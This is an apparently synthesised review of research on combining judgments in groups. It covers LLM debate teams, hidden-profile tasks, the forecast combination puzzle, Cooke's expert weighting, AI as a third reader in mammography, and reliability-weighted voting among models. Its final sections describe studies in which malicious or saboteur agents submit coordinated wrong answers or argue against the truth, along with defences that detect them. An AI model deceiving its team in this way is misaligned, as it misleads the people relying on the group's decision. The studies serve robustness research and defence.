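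Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debates among ten copies of a small model with agents that revised their answers alone. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) and was never more accurate. Agents conformed at high rates even when they saw only two peers. In some settings, the final vote scored up to 32 percentage points below ideal selection.

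The strictest comparison sets the same limit on reasoning tokens for a single agent and a team. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team this way, using questions that require combining several facts. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two benchmarks.

| Limit on reasoning tokens | One agent | Best team design |
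|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

The teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, the single agent did better at 1,000, and the difference disappeared at 10,000. The teams' advantage at 100 tokens came mostly from Google's Gemini models, whose reasoning tokens the researchers could count only approximately. With the other two models, the advantage was about two percentage points.

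Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that members of a team pass on. If the messages contain only what the members derived from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. Summarising and forwarding material can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so a perfect reader of C would do at least as well as a perfect reader of M.

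The argument does not always hold, because a real model may use a long or confusing text badly, and a team that works through the text in steps may then do better. Tran and Kiela confirmed this by replacing parts of the text with random words. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the text, but the team did better when they replaced 70%. The inequality also applies only when one agent has access to everything the team knows, so it doesn't rule out an advantage for a team whose members hold different facts or are different models with different knowledge.

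### When only one member is right

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how individual answers changed during discussion. Groups of three language models solved versions of a logic puzzle in which players choose which cards would test a rule. The researchers compared these groups with 500 recorded chats in which people worked on the same kind of puzzle.

Each group's score was the average of its members' final scores. Human groups improved on their average initial score in 64% of chats, but they beat their best member's initial score in only 18% and fell below it in 48%. Model groups beat their best member's initial score in 7% to 50% of runs and fell below it in 22% to 41%, depending on the models.

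Discussion among the three models helped most when an immediate vote would have failed, and tended to do harm when a vote would have succeeded. When exactly one model started with the right answer, all three ended with it in about half of the runs, which a vote could not have achieved if the other two agreed on a wrong answer. When two started out right, all three also ended up right only about half the time, and the average score fell slightly. Even when all three started out right, at least one finished with a worse answer in 35% of runs.

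Mixing models raised the average improvement but made it harder to preserve the best initial answer. Tak and colleagues attribute both effects to the greater variety of starting answers, and found no additional benefit from mixing once they controlled for this variety. Model groups also followed majorities more than people did. When only one member had initially chosen a card, people nearly always mentioned it, while models often did not.

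Members with specialist training may have more influence than a minority of ordinary members. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, connected 48 agents in networks and had them judge medical statements over ten rounds. Adding models with extra training in fields such as medicine or chemistry greatly changed how much the agents agreed, and some agents consistently influenced their neighbours more than others did. Giving agents professional titles changed how individual agents revised their judgements but had little effect on overall agreement.

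Savcisens and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, and many of the specialists had trained in fields unrelated to medicine, so the result does not show that the networks deferred to the right agents. Adding the specialists also made the agents' initial opinions more varied, which could change the level of agreement even if no agent recognised expertise.

### Groups whose facts are spread among members

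Discussion has the most to offer a group like the three people judging a suspect, who each knew a different fact in the suspect's favour. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because the facts that reveal the right answer are scattered among the members, while the facts they all share favour a wrong one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), by Li, Naito and Shirado, introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks adapted from psychology or generated automatically. According to Pappu and colleagues, the paper's main finding is that groups of language models fail to combine the scattered information, much as human groups do.

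In one version of the paper's own election task, each agent knows the hidden facts about one candidate. Teams that were told who knew what had an average error of 3.8, compared with 5.0 for teams that were not. The comparison figure, 2.6, is the error of a single agent that received all the facts, not of a team member. The informed teams' relative shortfall, 17%, was no larger than its standard error.

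Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) examined how a model makes the final decision from notes on a group's discussion in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*. On HiddenBench, Qwen2.5-7B was right 91% of the time when the notes contained only facts that one member alone knew, about 70% when they contained all the facts, and 6% when they contained only the shared facts.

Giving more weight to facts that few members know, as these figures might suggest, helped only when those facts happened to be the useful ones. Imel and colleagues tested this with 60 new tasks, varying which members held which facts. Each task had five facts supporting the right answer, three supporting a wrong one and four that were irrelevant. Averaged over all the arrangements, keeping the facts that the fewest members held worked no better than keeping a random selection (64.0% compared with 64.5% for Qwen).

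The model that made the decision also gave more weight to facts that the notes attributed to several agents. The extra weight was unwarranted because the agents had not discovered these facts independently; the researchers had given the same facts to all four. Counting each fact once for every agent holding it gives three shared misleading facts a total count of twelve and five private useful facts a total of five. When the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, removing the agents' names from the notes raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points.

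These tests used scripted discussions in which every agent stated all its facts. When the agents talked freely, the model did worse with the full transcript than with no notes. The agents had not brought up the evidence needed for the decision, and no method of selecting notes did better than another.

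## Records of real forecasts, expert panels and medical screening

Researchers can't control what economists, engineers or radiologists know, as they can with agents in a scripted discussion, but these experts' past judgments are often on record. Researchers can use those records to check whether weighting people by past performance would have improved real decisions.

### The forecast combination puzzle

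Economists often combine several forecasts of the same quantity, such as next year's inflation. A simple average is often more accurate than one that gives more weight to forecasters with smaller past errors, even though the weighting ought to help. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) recounts their finding that the best weighting schemes often adapted to the data very little or not at all.

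The usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights cost more than the ideal weights would gain. Suppose two forecasters are right on average and err independently, with typical errors of 1 and 1.2 percentage points. The ideal weights are 59% and 41%, but a simple average has a mean squared error only 3.4% higher. An economist who doesn't know the ideal weights can use the ones that would have worked best in the past. If errors are normally distributed, this raises the expected squared error above the ideal by a proportion of

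(k − 1)/(n − k)

where k is the number of forecasters and n is the number of past forecasts from each.

With 20 quarters of data, estimating the weights raises the squared error by 5.6%, so the simple average is better. The estimated weights become more accurate only after 32 quarters, or eight years. With ten forecasters and 40 quarters, estimating the weights raises the squared error by 30%, and few groups have forecasters who differ enough to make that worthwhile. Short track records cause the same problem for voting weights.

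Research on the puzzle supports this explanation. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis showed that estimated weights can be further from the ideal than equal weights are. The explanation also requires the ideal weights to offer only a small gain over equal weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites work by Graham Elliott showing that this gain is often too small to make up for estimation error.

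A longer record does not always help, because economies change and the best forecaster of one decade may do badly in the next. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) concludes that two combinations of the same forecasts need surprisingly different weights before their accuracy differs meaningfully.

### Cooke's method for expert panels

Governments and companies sometimes ask panels of experts to estimate quantities that existing data can't determine, such as the risk from an invasive fish. Roger Cooke's *classical model* weights each expert by their performance on test questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes the method and tests it on 33 studies, in which panels of 4 to 21 experts answered 7 to 17 test questions.

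The test questions come from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organisers know them or will learn them later. For each question, an expert typically gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The method then calculates two scores:

- *Statistical accuracy* is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were correct would fit the answers at least as badly by chance. It is a strict test of calibration.
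- *Information* measures how concentrated the expert's estimates are. Without it, experts could do well simply by giving very wide ranges.

An expert's statistical accuracy score falls steeply as more true values fall outside the expert's ranges. Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and the true values are spread evenly above and below the expert's medians. The standard formula gives a score of about 0.83 if two true values fall outside the ranges, 0.10 if four do and 0.002 if six do.

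An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold get no weight, and the method sets that threshold to give the combined estimate the best score. The resulting weights can be extreme. In 12 of the 33 studies, the most commonly used version of the method produced combined estimates identical to the best expert's.

### Testing the weights on new questions

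Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when Colson and Cooke set and tested the weights on the same questions. This comparison favours performance weights, because experts who were merely lucky on those questions get more weight. A better test would use the quantities the panels were asked to estimate, but the true values of those quantities rarely become known. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split.

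Performance weights then did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would have a probability of 0.1%. On average, the combined score for performance weights was 1.4 times that for equal weights, down from 3.4 times when the same questions served both purposes.

The advantage came entirely from more concentrated estimates. The weighted panels had about twice the information score of the equally weighted ones, but only three-quarters of their statistical accuracy. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of accuracy small, since individual experts' scores often differ by a factor of thousands. But 20% of ten questions is only two, too few to reveal much overconfidence, so this test may not penalize narrow ranges enough. When half the questions were held back for testing, performance weights did better in 22 studies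 and their average advantage fell to 1.3 times. Basing the weights on fewer questions could also have caused that decline.

In their later overview, *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) describe performance-weighted panels as both more informative and more statistically accurate. The earlier results support the claim about accuracy only when the weights are tested on the same questions used to set them.

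Justin Eggstaff and colleagues examined 62 earlier studies and found that the performance-weighted panel's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's in 74% of predictions. The median's distance from the truth isn't used to set the weights, so this result gives performance weighting some independent support. However, the 75 million predictions compared reused the same experts and questions many times, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

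Critics have found less benefit from performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights without it and tested them on that question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40.

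Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve the same weight. If the analyst removes one tail to test the panel on it, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel gives tails only a 32% chance.

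The calculation is correct, but it relies on a balanced sample. With seven heads and three tails from a fair coin, the same procedure makes performance weights look better than they are. Over many samples of independent tosses, these errors cancel out, and the procedure correctly measures how well weights based on one fewer toss predict a new toss. This only partly vindicates the critics, because Cooke's scores apply to sets of questions, not single ones. Colson and Cooke also report that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those the method's standard software produces.

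### Why the two fields differ

Weighting seems to work better for expert panels than for economic forecasts, partly because the experts differ more. In the typical panel, the best expert's statistical accuracy was 890,000 times the worst expert's. That ratio exaggerates the practical difference, because the score falls steeply with each extra error. But Colson and Cooke report in their overview that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Even a short test can identify an expert who is badly overconfident, and giving that person no weight can improve the panel considerably. Economists usually have to rank forecasters who are almost equally good, which is harder.

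Performance weights also have a larger advantage over equal weights when the panel includes at least one accurate expert. When the best expert passed the usual 5% test of statistical accuracy, the performance-weighted panel's score on new questions averaged 1.54 times the equal-weighted score. When no expert passed, the ratio was 1.14. The number of experts and test questions had no clear effect.

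The fields also differ in how well past questions represent future ones. A forecaster's record on inflation concerns the same quantity that economists want to predict, although the economy may have changed. An expert panel's test questions must have answers that can be checked, but the questions that matter to the client often have none. Someone who knows the latest measurements of an ice sheet may be no better than a colleague at predicting its behaviour over the next century. Splitting the test questions into two sets can't detect this problem, because both sets contain the same kind of question.

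### When only the AI suspects cancer

In the breast screening programmes discussed here, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either suspects cancer, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some studies have added AI software as a third reader. The mammograms it flags also go to the meeting, so researchers can compare how the meeting treats flags from radiologists and from the AI.

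Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, made this comparison for nearly 55,000 women screened in Sweden in 2021 and 2022. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the Swedish figures below. The German figures were calculated by subtraction from the totals published in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a study of 15,356 women. The last column multiplies the share of women recalled by the share of recalled women who had cancer.

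| Who suspected cancer | Women recalled | Cancer among women recalled | Cancers found per 100 cases discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: one radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Sweden: AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Sweden: both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| Sweden: AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| Sweden: all three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |
| Germany: one or both radiologists, not AI | 39.8% | 3.1% | 1.2 |
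| Germany: AI only | 17.3% | 6.7% | 1.2 |
| Germany: AI and at least one radiologist | 76.0% | 33.5% | 25.4 |

At the Swedish meetings, women were about three times as likely to be recalled when only one radiologist had suspected cancer as when only the AI had flagged it, although the AI-only cases led to more cancers found per case discussed. The AI also carried less weight as a second opinion. When one radiologist suspected cancer, 57.2% of women were recalled if the other radiologist agreed, compared with 38.6% if the AI had also flagged the case. But the women recalled after two radiologists agreed were only a tenth as likely to have cancer as those recalled after a radiologist and the AI agreed.

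The German meetings showed a similar but weaker pattern. Among the 414 women recalled after only radiologists had flagged them, 13 cancers were found, or one for every 32 recalls. Among the 149 women recalled after only the AI had flagged them, 10 cancers were found, or one for every 15 recalls.

These figures suggest that the meetings gave the AI too little weight, but they don't prove it. If the radiologists could tell which few of the AI's suspicions were serious, they would recall few women and find cancer in a large share of them, as in the table, without making any mistake. Dembrower and colleagues also point out that the AI may respond to signs less obvious to a radiologist.

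The cancer rate among women who were not recalled after the meetings is unknown. If 3% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, more of them should have been recalled, since women flagged by radiologists were recalled at about that level of risk. The Swedish researchers planned to look for cancers that appeared before the next screening. The German study can't be used to estimate the rate, because it counted women as free of cancer if the meeting recommended no further tests.

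The number of cancers found is also an incomplete measure of how much weight a reader deserves, because it ignores how aggressive those cancers are. In Germany, the AI detected 102 of the 115 cancers, compared with 88 for the average radiologist. But all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a low-risk type, while the 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. (One of the 13 was in a woman whom the AI had flagged because of her other breast.)

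AI can improve a screening programme even if meetings give it too little weight. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, another study of the German programme, screening with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Recall rates were similar, but the effect on recall varies between programmes. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that recall fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It attributes such differences to the threshold for flagging a case and the way programmes settle disagreements, not to the algorithm.

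### Combining doctors' and language models' diagnoses

Radiologists in a consensus meeting decide how much the AI's opinion counts, but a formula can decide this instead. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and combined the doctors' and models' answers by computer. The doctors and models did not see one another's answers, so they could not defer to one another.

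Each member's list gave a diagnosis a score equal to the member's weight divided by the diagnosis's position on the list, and these scores were added across members. For example, a model with a weight of 1.5 might list pneumonia first and heart failure second, while a doctor with a weight of 1 lists only heart failure. Pneumonia then scores 1.5 and heart failure scores 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, so the group ranks heart failure first.

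The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A member gained weight for each correct answer, and gained more if the others were wrong. Each model had its own weight, but all the doctors shared one because many had solved only a few cases.

Four of the five models did better than the average doctor, and all five together did better than 85% of the doctors. Adding one doctor improved the accuracy of every model. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally helped groups of doctors slightly. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

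Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to the different errors doctors and models make. The table shows how often one included the correct diagnosis when the other left it out, with ranges across the five models.

| Who left out the correct diagnosis | Share of all cases | Who included it | Share of the cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 34–54% | One doctor | 30–38% |
| One model | 34–54% | Five doctors combined | 55–65% |
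| One doctor | 49% | One model | 31–51% |
| Five doctors combined | 22% | One model | 17–32% |

The errors were still far from independent. A doctor included the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in at most 38% of those that a model had missed, so cases that were hard for models also tended to be hard for doctors. The advantage came mainly from doctors and models tending to give different wrong answers. Diagnosis has tens of thousands of possible answers, so a few correct ones can outscore many scattered errors, whereas in a yes-or-no decision everyone who is wrong votes for the same answer. Models shared wrong diagnoses with one another more often than with doctors, which made an additional model less useful as a check.

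The learned weights usually beat equal weights, unlike in economic forecasting. The group had about 400 cases from which to learn only a few weights, and the models differed considerably in accuracy. With equal weights, groups that included models still generally outperformed individual doctors and models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining different kinds of members, and less of it from weighting them.

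The gains may be smaller in practice. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, so very common and very difficult cases may be under-represented, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they measured as an upper limit. The models are also old by 2026 standards, and newer ones might leave less for doctors to correct or make different errors. A doctor who received the group's diagnosis as advice would still have to decide whether to follow it, and people in laboratory studies of AI advice often make that decision badly.

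### Which records allow a fair comparison

Researchers need every member's input and the correct answer in every case to find out whether other weights would have produced better decisions. Records of economic forecasts often include both, as do the cases used by Zöller and colleagues. Expert panels keep all their inputs, but the answers to the most important questions are usually missing. Screening records may show who flagged each mammogram, but they show whether a woman had cancer mainly if she was recalled. They are therefore more complete for decisions to act on a suspicion than for decisions to dismiss one.

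Even a complete record can't show how people would have behaved under different weights. Lehnen and colleagues estimate that replacing one radiologist with the AI would have detected 110 or 111 of the 115 cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists. The estimate assumes that those at the meeting would have made the same decisions without the replaced radiologist's opinion. It also leaves out any cancer that none of the three readers flagged, since nobody would have looked for it.

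None of these records covers a deployed team of AI agents, so they can't show whether such teams weight their members well. A comparable record would have to include each agent's answer before it saw the others', the weight the team gave that answer, and the correct answer even when the team took no action.

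## Tests of voting rules that estimate each model's reliability

On benchmark questions, researchers have every model's first answer and the correct answer, which the operators of deployed teams usually lack. Researchers can therefore apply different voting rules to the same answers and compare the results. The rules estimate a model's reliability from its stated confidence, its past results or how often it agrees with other models.

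### Whether stated confidence deserves any weight

Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, tested a panel of three models from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 1,500 true-or-false claims, with three runs per claim. The panel's stated confidence averaged about 83%, but the panel was right 73% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 73.2% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for an equal vote.

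This is weaker evidence against weighting by confidence than it looks. If each model's weight was its stated confidence, one model could overrule the other two only when its confidence exceeded the sum of theirs. That can't happen when all three confidences are at least 50%, so the weighted vote would almost always match the equal vote. Log-odds weights would let a model with 95% confidence (a weight of 2.94) overrule two with 70% (0.85 each), but they would also magnify any overconfidence.

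*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) provides stronger evidence against comparing confidence between models. In its pool of 18 models, those with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. When one model solved a task and another failed it, the more confident of the two was right less than half the time. Confidence did help in the small test described earlier, where a single model gave all the answers. A single model probably uses its own confidence scale fairly consistently, but one model's 90% may indicate a lower chance of being correct than another's 70%.

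Discussion makes confidence less informative. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) recorded confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 in debates among three to seven agents. Average confidence rose by 10.5 points to 89.3 in debates that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.5 points to 93.1 in those that ended with a right one. These figures imply starting averages of about 79 and 88, so the gap shrank from nearly 9 points to less than 4.

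Debate length may explain part of the difference in confidence gains. About 39% of debates that ended with the right answer stopped after one round, compared with 11% of those that ended with a wrong one, and confidence can't rise within a single round. If the averages include these one-round debates, confidence in longer debates rose by about 12 points when the final answer was wrong and 9 points when it was right. Confidence still rose at least as much when the group was wrong, so a system that uses confidence at all should use the figure each model gives before the discussion.

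### Shared errors and the effective number of votes

Sasahara and colleagues suggested detecting shared errors by comparing how often a panel splits with how often it would split if its members were independent. Published results allow similar comparisons for two panels. The members of Stan and Napoletano's panel had estimated reliabilities of 73.8%, 68.4% and 67.8%. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) had four models judge which of two answers people would prefer, using the UltraFeedback dataset. Two of the four were right 73% and 72% of the time, and the comparison assumes 72% for all four.

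| Panel and measure | Expected if errors were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Three models: accuracy of equal vote | 78.4% | 73.4% |
| Three models: unanimous answers that were wrong | 7% | 18% |
| Four models: questions on which they disagreed | 73% | 52% |
| Four models: accuracy of equal vote | 81% | 72% |

The members of both panels agreed on wrong answers too often to be independent, as did the nine models studied by Rozza and colleagues. The expected figures for the four models are rough, but even if two of them were right only 65% of the time, an equal vote of independent members would be right 77% of the time.

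For the panel of three, the figures imply that an average pair of models was right together on about 56% of questions, compared with 49% under independence. With an average reliability p of 0.7, the correlation ρ between two members' errors is

ρ = (0.557 − 0.490) / (0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.32

This is an approximation, because the reliabilities include moves made during discussion and the 18% may cover other questions too. It gives an idea of how much shared errors cost. The share of members who are right varies from question to question, and correlation makes it vary more. A panel of n members with correlation ρ has the same variation as a panel of

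n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members. Three votes with a correlation of 0.32 are therefore worth about 1.8 independent ones, and ten are worth about 2.6. However many models the panel adds, the number never exceeds 1/0.32, or about 3.1.

This may help explain why Pitre and colleagues found that failures did not fall significantly when teams grew from three to seven agents. But their agents also influenced one another, and the group overrode an initially correct minority in 11.4% of debates with three agents and 17.7% with seven.

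Some shared errors arise because models favor the same answer position. In a test by Ai and colleagues with two options per question, GPT-3.5 chose the first option 76% of the time and a small Llama model 62% of the time. Models with the same preference will tend to be wrong together when the second option is correct. Showing each model the options in a separate random order would remove this source of shared error without making either model more accurate.

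### Weights from accuracy and agreement

When errors are independent and each question has K possible answers, Ai and colleagues prove that the best weight for a member with reliability p is

log((K − 1)·p / (1 − p))

With two possible answers, this is the log-odds weight. With four, a member who is right half the time gets a weight of 1.10, instead of the zero it would get with two, because guessing would be right only a quarter of the time. The proof assumes that the options appear in random order, so that errors don't systematically favor any option.

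The formula requires each member's reliability, which is normally estimated by checking past answers. Ai and colleagues instead estimate it from how often members agree. Two independent members with reliabilities p and q agree on a yes-or-no question with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Doubling that probability and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Take three members, A, B and C, with reliabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%. A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the third gives

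(2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so p is 0.9, the correct value for A. No answer key is necessary, provided that members are better than chance. Ai and colleagues fit all the agreement rates at once, which also works for larger panels.

Shared errors can distort this calculation. If B and C share enough mistakes to agree on 82% of questions instead of 62%, the same formula estimates accuracy at 99% for B, 83% for C and 74% for A, the best member. B's vote then outweighs the other two combined, so B alone decides the group's answer. The group is right 80% of the time, compared with 82% for an equal vote and 90% for A alone.

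Ai and colleagues also propose a rule called *inverse surprising popularity*, which needs no reliability estimates. It counts the votes for an answer and subtracts the support that past patterns would predict if every other member had answered differently. In their example, two members are always right and two answer by coin toss on a yes-or-no question. When the two pairs disagree, each answer has two votes. The predicted support is 1.67 for the reliable pair's answer and 2.33 for the other, so the scores are +0.33 and −0.33 and the rule picks the right answer.

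They prove that under independence this rule gives the correct answer a larger average lead than an equal vote does. As with Manfredi's weights, a larger average lead does not guarantee higher accuracy. But in a simulation with two possible answers and four members whose accuracies were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the rule was right 90.5% of the time and an equal vote 85.1%. The best member was right 90.3% of the time, too close to the rule's result to tell them apart with 10,000 questions.

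On real questions, the weights estimated from agreement matched or slightly outperformed inverse surprising popularity. The table shows the results for the agreement-based weights. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, and the ARMMAN task is to predict which women will drop out of a phone-based maternal health programme. The panels of eight add a weaker model from each of the four families.

| Dataset | Best member | Equal vote, four models | Estimated weights, four models | Equal vote, eight models | Estimated weights, eight models |
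|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 73.1% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 70.2% | 72.4% |
| MMLU | 91.0% | 89.3% | 90.4% | 87.2% | 88.5% |
| ARMMAN | 85.3% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 84.4% | 85.1% |

With four models, the weighted panel beats the equal vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points. These gains are unlikely to be chance, since the smallest t-statistic was 3.2. The panel beats its best member by only about half a point on two datasets and loses to it on MMLU. Ai and colleagues exclude the best member from their formal comparison because identifying it requires knowing the correct answers. That is reasonable for unlabelled data, but anyone who can check a few hundred answers could find the best model and use it alone.

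Some of the gain over the equal vote may come from breaking ties. Four models can split two against two, and even slightly unequal weights then select the stronger pair, whereas an equal vote would need a coin toss. A panel of three or five would have fewer ties. Weighting mattered more when the models differed in ability. Across 16 panels and three datasets, it beat the equal vote in 47 of 48 cases, by up to 14 points.

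The results for the panels of eight show the limits of the reliability estimates. Adding four weaker models lowered the weighted panel's accuracy on every dataset and left it below the best member. Extra members can't make a group less accurate if the weights are correct and errors are independent, but models from the same family probably share errors, which inflates their weights.

### Correcting confidence as results come in

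Armstrong's system, also called MARGIN, keeps confidence as the basis for weights but corrects it for each model. It tracks how often the model has recently been right and how confident it has recently been, and calculates

corrected confidence = stated confidence × recent accuracy / recent average confidence

If a model usually states 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time, the voting rule corrects its next 90% to 60%. Each new result makes up 4% of the running averages, so older results gradually count for less. The rule uses the corrected figures as the models' weights.

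MARGIN keeps separate averages for low, medium and high confidence bands. Until a band has many results, MARGIN relies mostly on the model's overall correction. After 25 results, the band's own ratio counts for only 20%. If models rarely state confidence below 67%, nearly all their answers will fall in the top band, and the correction amounts to one multiplier per model. That multiplier can change which model gets the most weight, but it can't show which of a model's own answers are doubtful.

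Right and wrong answers change the running average at the same rate. Armstrong proves that changing it faster after failures would bias the estimate. If failures changed the average at twice the rate of successes, a model that is right 80% of the time would appear to be right 67% of the time.

The experiments covered programming, question answering and mathematics. Armstrong tested how MARGIN and five other methods that also updated their corrections after each result performed when the type of question changed. MARGIN had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy in two changes between programming benchmarks. In a change between question-answering benchmarks, it beat four of the five methods, and the comparison with the fifth was inconclusive.

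In separate programming tests, choosing answers by corrected confidence gave the right answer more often than choosing by raw confidence on two of three benchmarks, by 4.3 and 14.0 percentage points. These gains don't establish that MARGIN beats an equal vote or the best model, because raw confidence is easy to beat when it ranks models as badly as it did on BigCodeBench.

In the programming tests, two programs count as the same answer only if their code matches almost exactly, which independent models will seldom achieve on longer tasks. The vote then often amounts to picking the program from the model with the highest corrected confidence, with no majority to overrule the choice if that program is wrong.

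MARGIN needs feedback on whether past answers were right, and in the main experiments it received this for every usable answer. Programming suits it because automatic tests supply that feedback. A panel that advises on medical or legal questions may wait months for an outcome, or never get one.

### Reputation built over debates

A reputation system can also work without an answer key, by judging members on their behaviour. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed one for debates in which some agents may be malicious. In their example, ten agents solve a geometry problem. Three malicious agents with high reputations submit the same wrong answer, and the other seven submit the right one. If past reputation alone sets the weights, the wrong answer wins when the three agents' average weight is more than 2.33 times that of the other seven.

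MiniRep adjusts each agent's past reputation based on its current answer. It first scores the answer by its agreement with the other agents' answers and by a small language model's check of its content. Agents that run on the same model don't count as independent support. A second program checks for signs of manipulation, such as an unexpected change of answer between rounds. The system then caps the combined influence of agents that share a model, selects some of the agents and takes a weighted vote. After the vote, it uses the same evidence to update every agent's reputation.

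The researchers compared MiniRep with seven alternatives, including an equal vote and several established reputation systems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, MiniRep was right 66.75% of the time without attacks, 7.5 percentage points more than the best alternative. Under attack, MiniRep was right 61.95% of the time and the best alternative 54.37%. MiniRep beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack conditions on MATH. On the other tasks, classifying emotions and writing code, its results without attacks were mixed.

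MiniRep must lead the equal vote on MATH by at least 7.5 points, since the equal vote was one of the seven alternatives. The alternatives did not include the best agent working alone. The gain may come more from the model that checks answers than from reputation, because that model adds information that an equal vote lacks.

Reputation scores calculated without known correct answers have the same weakness as weights based on agreement. A member who is right when most others are wrong looks unreliable, and members who share a mistake can gain reputation from it. Limiting the influence of copies of the same model reduces this problem only when the shared errors come from that model. It also requires agents to keep a stable identity and the system to know which model each agent runs on.

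### A panel with persistent saboteurs

Stan and Napoletano measure each model's reliability more directly, using about 25 questions with known answers. The models then discuss each claim for three rounds. In each round, a model proposes an answer, accepts another model's answer or challenges it. The method counts each move as evidence for or against an answer and does not use the arguments.

If r is a member's measured reliability and r̄ is the panel's average, the method calculates

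μ = b + κ(r − r̄)

and keeps the result between 0.05 and 0.95. It chooses b and κ by testing different values on the labelled questions. A member that makes one move gets the weight log(μ/(1 − μ)), which is negative if μ is below one half. The researchers also tested a more detailed version that learns which wrong answers each member tends to give.

They then replaced one or two of the three members with saboteurs, language models instructed to argue against the truth. The saboteurs did so both while the method measured reliability and afterwards. The table shows accuracy on the true-or-false claims.

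| Rule | No saboteur | One saboteur | Two saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| Equal vote among members who beat chance on labelled questions | 72.6% | 75.1% | 66.1% |
| Weights from measured reliability | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Weights from measured reliability and typical errors | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Standard regression on the same data | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% |
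| Reliability estimated without right answers | 65.9% | 66.4% | 17.8% |

Without saboteurs, the panel weighted by measured reliability was 1.7 points more accurate than the equal vote, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 2.4. The best member alone was right 74.4% of the time. The weighted panel was 0.6 points more accurate than that member, but the interval of −0.4 to 1.6 includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. On two benchmarks with three or four possible answers, the weighted panel was about half a point less accurate than the equal vote.

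The tie with the best member is unsurprising because, with this panel's three reliabilities, 14 of the 20 combinations of b and κ that the researchers tried would let the strongest member outweigh the other two if each made one move. Log-odds weights for the same reliabilities would not. Giving the strongest member this much weight can be sensible when errors are correlated, because agreement between the other two is then weaker evidence.

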